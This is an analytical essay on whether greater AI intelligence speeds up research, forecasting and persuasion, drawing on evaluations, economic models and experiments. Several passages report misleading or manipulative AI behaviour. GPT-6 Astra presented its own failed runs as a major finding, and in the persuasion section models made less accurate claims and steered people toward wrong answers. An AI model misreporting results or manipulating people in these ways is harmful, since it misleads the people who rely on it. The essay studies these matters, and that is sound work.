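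OpenAI staff have described this division of labour in their own work, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's members, or 30% of its computing power, for three months to keep their best coding agents. Yet they said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Some specialists in the first stage of training had worked out ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

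These agents also succeeded more often, completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that some of this improvement may have come from staff changing the kinds of task they hand over, rather than from better models.

### Choosing the right experiment

Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing problems and experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results once the problem is chosen. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

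They divided the work between two agents to keep taste separate from programming skill. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never writes code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

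Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or NVIDIA. At least two experts tried each task under the same conditions, with the same coding agent but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

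The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because it uses their best results but averages the models' results over six attempts at each task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person, including salary. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

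Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the multiplier from how quickly the stronger participant reaches the weaker one's final score. Doubling a researcher's taste is supposed to help as much as doubling the speed of the experiments, but a multiplier of 2 calculated this way doesn't show that the weaker participant would catch up with twice the time. Older models such as o1 often failed to improve much on their first solution and mostly adjusted its settings, so with more time they might only have made more adjustments.

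Extra time also apparently helped the stronger model more. After 30 of the 40 hours, 43% of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 still led to a better result, compared with 21% of attempts by GPT-5. Quality and quantity therefore worked together here, as they did in AlphaGo Zero.

Extra thinking while experiments run may partly make up for a weaker model. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It began to predict results, decide when it would abandon an idea and search the literature more widely. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, which put it statistically level with Opus 5.5, though at 42% higher total cost. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

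Jaffe and Sherburn also rewrote four tasks so that the models could no longer see how well each submission did. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The change was not statistically significant, and the experts never had to work without scores, so they might have done worse without them too. Still, a drop is what one would expect if the models rely on being able to check their work.

None of the 540 official submissions that an AI grader classified contained an invention. The models adjusted known methods, combined them or changed some of their parts. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. The test therefore can't show whether people are better at inventing, because nobody needed an invention to do well. But the strongest human participants did take more care than Fable 5.1. They first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller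 than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, though it had the computing power to do so.

TASTE, a test from Anthropic, measures a different skill, choosing among research ideas before anyone has tried them. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models have to pick the one that experienced researchers prefer. Researchers agree with the test's answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 48% when set to low effort, about what it would get by guessing. Thinking longer raised its score to 60%, still below the researchers' level. However, the answers are researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgment than theirs could lose points for it.

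Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of tasks, drawn from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the points on the marking scheme.

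Poor judgment can waste good technical work, as one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows. In a small experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Running the experiment a thousand times would have given the same false result and made it look more certain.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round the following month. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of ability. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also preferred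 their own work to better work by people, which limits how much repeated attempts can help if the model has to pick the best one itself.

A model beat the experts on TasteVal, but no model was good enough on Epoch's test. TasteVal gives models a fixed problem, quick feedback and a numerical score, while Epoch asks them to decide what is worth reporting and how to present it. Both results would make sense if models have become very good at improving something they can measure but are still weaker at deciding what to measure.

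Even a clear measure of success is not always enough. Slay the Spire is a strategy card game in which players choose a route, fight monsters and build a deck. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. Players can take as long as they like on each turn, so the best players did not win by being quicker. The gap may close soon, since the best models could hardly win six months earlier.

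### Slow corporations and crowds of beginners

If machines eventually match the best human researchers, a company could run huge numbers of them at high speed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (AI Futures Project, 2025) presents a thought experiment about how much this would help. It describes an AI company that has to do a year's research in one week. The company has fewer and less able staff than a normal one, but enough extra chips to do as much computation for experiments in that week as the normal company does in a year. Most people would expect the slow corporation to achieve much less than the normal one.

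A third hypothetical company has researchers who are all as good as the world's best. They vastly outnumber the normal company's staff and have 50 years to work for each calendar year. From their point of view the chips run more slowly, so the company has the same total computation as the other two. If less time and worse staff would greatly slow research, there is some reason to think that more time and better staff would greatly speed it up.

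The thought experiment is a good reply to people who think that only the number of chips matters, but speeding up may help less than slowing down hurts. Write *L* for the researchers' work and *C* for the computation in their experiments, and set both to 1 for the normal company. If the two are equally important, a standard formula for research output is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

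where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. Take 0.61, the value that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses for different research tasks. With a fiftieth of the normal work, research is about 19 times slower. With 50 times the normal work, it is only 2.6 times faster, because the researchers are soon waiting for experiments. If σ were 1, the change would be about sevenfold in both directions. Estimates for researchers and computation vary widely, so the thought experiment cannot settle how large the speed-up would be.

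Greater ability might still help in a way that extra hours would not. A researcher with excellent taste learns more from each experiment and so needs fewer. For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on computation. In the formula, better taste increases *C* as well as *L*.

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, also objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Economists often imply this by describing research effort with a single number. In AI research, it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

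His model instead divides research into tasks and gives AI two properties. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. Efficiency is like having more workers. Because the tasks complement each other, a shortage of one holds back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and human researchers supply an amount of work *L*, research output can never exceed

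$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

however many copies of the AI are running. With σ at 0.61 and AI able to do half the tasks, the limit is 5.9 times what the people could produce alone. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times. Past a certain point, another million copies make almost no difference, and learning to do one more kind of task makes a great deal.

Capability alone is not enough either. Suppose the AI's computers can do as much work as 1,000 researchers, and the company also has 1,000 people. Learning new tasks lets the AI spread its work more widely, but the AI and the people together never do more than the work of 2,000 researchers. To exceed that, the AI has to become more efficient or the company has to buy more computers.

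Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people, a scenario close to Good's intelligence explosion. This requires both properties to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He estimates the growth of capability from how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI can complete half the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

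Tadepalli expresses the results for capability and efficiency as returns, which both have to be above 1 for the acceleration to continue. His main estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, both were high enough in 49%, only capability was in 37%, and only efficiency was in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too uncertain.

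On these figures, AI seems to be learning new tasks quickly, and the more likely shortage is of efficient workers to do them. This result applies to fixed computing power and depends on the model's definitions, so it is not straightforward evidence that quantity can replace better thinking. Within a task, Tadepalli treats doing the work extremely well as equivalent to doing it adequately but efficiently, so a brilliant proof strategy can count the same as a thousand ordinary ones produced efficiently. He accepts that this keeps part of the assumption he objects to, though he finds that assumption easier to believe about one task than about research as a whole. The model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments.

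### What a million times more computation buys

Quantity can replace better thinking when a weaker mind has some chance of finding the answer, the answer can be reliably recognised, and the number of attempts needed is affordable. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

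The same budget would then cover about a million times as many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, this would raise its chance of success from one in a million to about 63%, provided that the attempts were independent and a checker could find the right one. The same increase would let a chess program that examines every move search only about four half-moves deeper. A model that cannot produce the answer, or has no way to identify the correct result, might gain nothing.

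## How much does greater intelligence achieve in the world?

A mind that makes the best possible plan may still fail because it lacks information, equipment or time. Genewein and colleagues, who doubt that AI will level off near human intelligence, warn that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Nobody can be certain, for instance, that it could cure ageing or copy a human brain into a computer.

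A machine far more intelligent than people might do hardly any better than they do at some tasks. According to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), this can happen because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that no amount of intelligence is enough to do it well.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

No intelligence can predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small uncertainties in it grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives a worked example in which a ball bounces between three discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm long.

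Suppose that the ball's position is uncertain by a tiny distance. The ball may then hit a disc slightly to one side of the expected point, where the curved edge faces a slightly different way. The possible paths leave the disc at different angles and spread apart on the way to the next one. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least

$$\frac{2L}{R} = \frac{2 \times 5}{2} = 5$$

Even if somebody knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be

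$$10^{-10} \times 5^{12} \approx 0.024 \text{ metres}$$

That is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next disc or miss it. A faster computer would not help, because the geometry is already simple. Better instruments would not help much either, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

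A machine could still be much better at this than a person. Someone who measures the ball's position to within a millimetre loses track of it after about two bounces, while a machine that measures ten million times as precisely can follow it for 12. But each tenfold increase in precision adds only about 1.4 bounces, and the machine can't get much beyond 12 bounces however intelligent it is.

The weather is also chaotic. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of the atmosphere are useful for several days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on a place's usual weather. They suggest the human brain may also be partly chaotic. If so, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how somebody would react to what it said, which would make people harder to manipulate.

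Chaotic systems can still have predictable patterns. Weather records show how often it rains in London in November, even though nobody knows whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns, but add that in some chaotic systems the patterns change unpredictably.

One can also get good results in a chaotic system by controlling or avoiding the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps, where they can predict its path. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum (a rod hanging from another rod), which swings chaotically but stays upright if a motor shakes it fast enough.

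The same essay objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people have built cities and cured diseases. To show that machines could do little better, the argument would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. The pinball example doesn't establish this. It shows a limit on particular predictions, which is little evidence about what a superintelligence could achieve overall.

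### Experiments that take their own time

Many problems are hard because nobody has made the necessary observations. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. He also argues that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider, which takes years to build.

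Kelly also doubts that simulations can replace experiments. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check against reality whether the omission matters. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does. He agrees that simulations can speed up research by showing which experiments are most promising.

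*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of the essay, lists four ways to speed up experimental research. Researchers can run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose better ones. Laboratory robots already test many chemicals in parallel. The reply also points out that treating ageing might not require fully understanding cells, if doctors could repair damage faster than it built up.

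People have also been slow to use what they already had. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. *Think Twice* cites this as evidence that a cleverer mind could discover a great deal without new observations. The balloon is a good example because it needed no new science, but it was chosen with hindsight, and nobody knows how many similar discoveries remain to be made.

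Kelly is therefore right that thinking can't replace a collider, but he goes too far in suggesting that thinking may be only a small part of science. It also determines how many experiments a project needs. Suppose a project requires five years of thinking and ten experiments that take six months each, and that each experiment depends on the one before. If the researchers think *s* times as fast and need *n* experiments, the project takes

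$$T = \frac{5}{s} + 0.5\,n \text{ years}$$

With *s* = 1 and *n* = 10, that is ten years. Thinking ten times as fast reduces it to 5.5 years, and thinking 100 times as fast reduces it to 5.05, so the second tenfold increase saves less than six months. When experiments are slow, better judgment helps more than faster thinking because it can reduce the number of experiments needed. If researchers needed only four, the waiting time would fall from five years to two, which no increase in thinking speed could achieve.

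Even a correct idea may take a long time to confirm. The mathematician Terence Tao told the story of the astronomer Johannes Kepler in a 2026 interview with Patel. Kepler first believed that the five regular solids, which include the cube, explained the spacing of the planets' orbits. The idea was beautiful, but it did not fit the positions Tycho Brahe had recorded over decades. After years of calculation with Brahe's records, Kepler announced in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse. He died in 1630, a year before Pierre Gassendi saw Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted.

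The idea that the Earth goes round the Sun took much longer to confirm. Nicolaus Copernicus's model, published in 1543, used circles and was not clearly more accurate than the old Earth-centred one. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but nobody measured such a shift convincingly until 1838. A modern computer could have done Kepler's calculations in moments, but astronomers would still have needed 29 years to observe a full orbit of Saturn, and a good enough telescope to measure the stars' shift.

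### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the economic concept of marginal returns to describe how much intelligence helps. An air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has no spare planes, hiring another pilot achieves nothing, so the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period.

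He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent machine: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, people and their laws, and physics. Human limits can persist even when a technology works well. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electric power, which did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit.

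Amodei expects many of these limits to weaken with time. At first, a superintelligent biologist would still have to wait for animal experiments. Later, it might invent a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish, or help build an instrument that collects the missing data. The returns to intelligence could therefore be high over twenty years even if they are low over the first.

His best-known estimate is that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He assumes there will be millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory work. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing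 method CRISPR.

Amodei gives several reasons to think that more talent would speed up such discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began with little money.

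These reasons are suggestive, but they don't establish a factor of ten. Successful researchers also attract better students and equipment, which may partly explain their later discoveries. Researchers may have spent some of the 25 years waiting for other tools. Amodei calls the figure a guess, and he runs a company that sells AI. But he does account for slow experiments, which is why he is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year.

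Amodei blames much of the slowness of medical trials on drugs that barely work, since researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit. They can detect a large benefit sooner and in fewer people. Regulators approved the messenger-RNA vaccines against COVID-19, for example, in nine months. A machine that designed better drugs could therefore shorten trials without speeding up the body's biological processes, although a treatment for ageing might still take decades to prove.

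### Forecasting world events

In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that allow a more direct test. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable because the world is partly random.

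The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, makes the idea of unavoidable error precise. It is the square of the difference between a forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% can expect a score of

$$0.7 \times (1-0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.7)^2 = 0.21$$

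Nobody can expect a better score on that question. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, which is only slightly worse. If most questions about world events were like this, even a perfect forecaster would score only a little better than a good one. But nobody knows the true chances, so nobody can calculate how much of the error is unavoidable.

The main test is ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

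AI caught up slightly earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. Seventeen systems also ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for computer-generated questions about data such as share prices. The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, and that the results fit a tie better than a win for AI. It planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

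*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. A team of all 274 programs did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points.

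In another Metaculus competition that summer, AI programs came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One competition is weak evidence about whether AI or humans forecast better in general, but together with the other results it makes it very unlikely that humans are much better on ordinary questions.

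Some of the apparent forecasting skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast, and it shows the AI that price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had an almost perfect correlation, 0.994, with the prices it saw. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

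But the same objection applies to the human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 entrants that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 and found none that reliably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. So the market questions can't show whether either has much skill beyond what the price already reflects. Copying a market can't explain the AI systems' good results on questions generated from data, though those questions suit a machine that can quickly look up many figures.

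AI systems seem to forecast well largely because they can do more research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research and analysis in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that people often rely on judgment only because they lack time for a full analysis.

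That is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people's slowness doesn't matter in most areas. It also suggests that speed and memory can make up for weaker judgment in forecasting. They do so less well on questions such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still consider AI worse than the top superforecasters on such questions.

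Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. Whether it continues to hold depends mainly on whether AI keeps improving at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's case that the improvement may now stop. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box-office takings, perhaps because the simple models were already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

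Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues try to make results hard to predict, for instance by limiting how much teams can spend on players, because people don't watch a match when they already know who will win. Forecasters can improve more on world events. Compared with answering 50% to every question, good forecasters improve the Brier score by about 0.04 in sports but by 0.13 on Metaculus. In the sports study, a forecaster with only the team records would have seemed close to the limit of predictability, although a much larger improvement was possible on other subjects.

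The post then places forecasters on a scale where the average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Professional superforecasters score about 35 and the best team 40 to 50. The post estimates that AI could eventually reach 56 or 65, assuming that AI's lead over people will resemble earlier advances in forecasting. Some of the numbers are guesses, and Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at only about 70%. Still, AI has improved rapidly since 2025, with no sign yet that it has reached a limit.

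### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the three largest experiments on persuasion, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more effective. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less.

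The most persuasive methods worked by packing a conversation with information, which a language model can recall much faster than a person. They also made the models' claims less accurate. These results show that AI can change opinions and that developers can make it more persuasive. But the experiments did not compare the models with trained human persuaders, and people give up nothing by changing an opinion in a survey.

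Other experiments did compare AI with people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the details, it did about as well as people. This counts against the idea that AI is a weak persuader, but it doesn't test the prediction about trained people, because the human debaters were ordinary participants.

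In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants followed the AI more often, and they earned less when it steered them towards wrong answers.

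The participants did act against their own interests, but unknowingly and with only small sums at stake. The human persuaders weren't professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that persuasion tests involve too little sacrifice, citing one in which the greatest sacrifice was giving a £20 bonus to charity. They would need to see AI outperform trained people at getting somebody to make a serious sacrifice, and few ethics committees would approve that experiment. The evidence suggests that AI is at least as persuasive as ordinary people, but it doesn't test the prediction.

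Chaos in the brain gives people only limited protection against persuasion. A persuader who talks to a million people needs to know which argument works best on average, not how each person will react. Experiments like Hackenburg's are a good way to find that argument.

### Where machines have gained most

Better methods can improve predictions of chaotic systems such as hurricanes. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). By early September, the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms up to 30% better than the official forecasts five days ahead, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

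An extra day of warning is valuable to a city that has to evacuate, even though forecasters still can't come close to predicting a storm a month ahead. The improvement also shows that decades of work and some of the world's fastest computers had not brought forecasters to the limit set by chaos. Even when a task has a firm limit, there can be room for useful improvement on the best existing methods.

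Computer security has no comparable delay between an idea and its result. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt. The network had no active defenders.

In laboratory science, by contrast, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in Science* that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The survey measures scientists' impressions rather than their output, but Kelly and Amodei would both expect this result.

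The largest gains are in areas where a machine can quickly and easily find out whether an idea works. A chess program can find out within seconds whether it has won, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and an attack on a network either succeeds or fails. Researchers can't produce hurricanes on demand, but decades of records let a model practise on past storms, and each new forecast can be checked within days. Forecasting companies also test programs on past world events. Hindustan Times explains that they can give a program only the information available before an event, see what it would have predicted, and repeat the test with different instructions, which is impossible with a person who remembers what happened.

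Self-driving cars show how learning slows down when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades, because each new version had to be safe enough to drive on real roads before it could collect more experience. They expect similar delays in medicine and economic policy, because experiments in those fields involve people, and societies probably won't let machines run them as fast as the machines can think of them.
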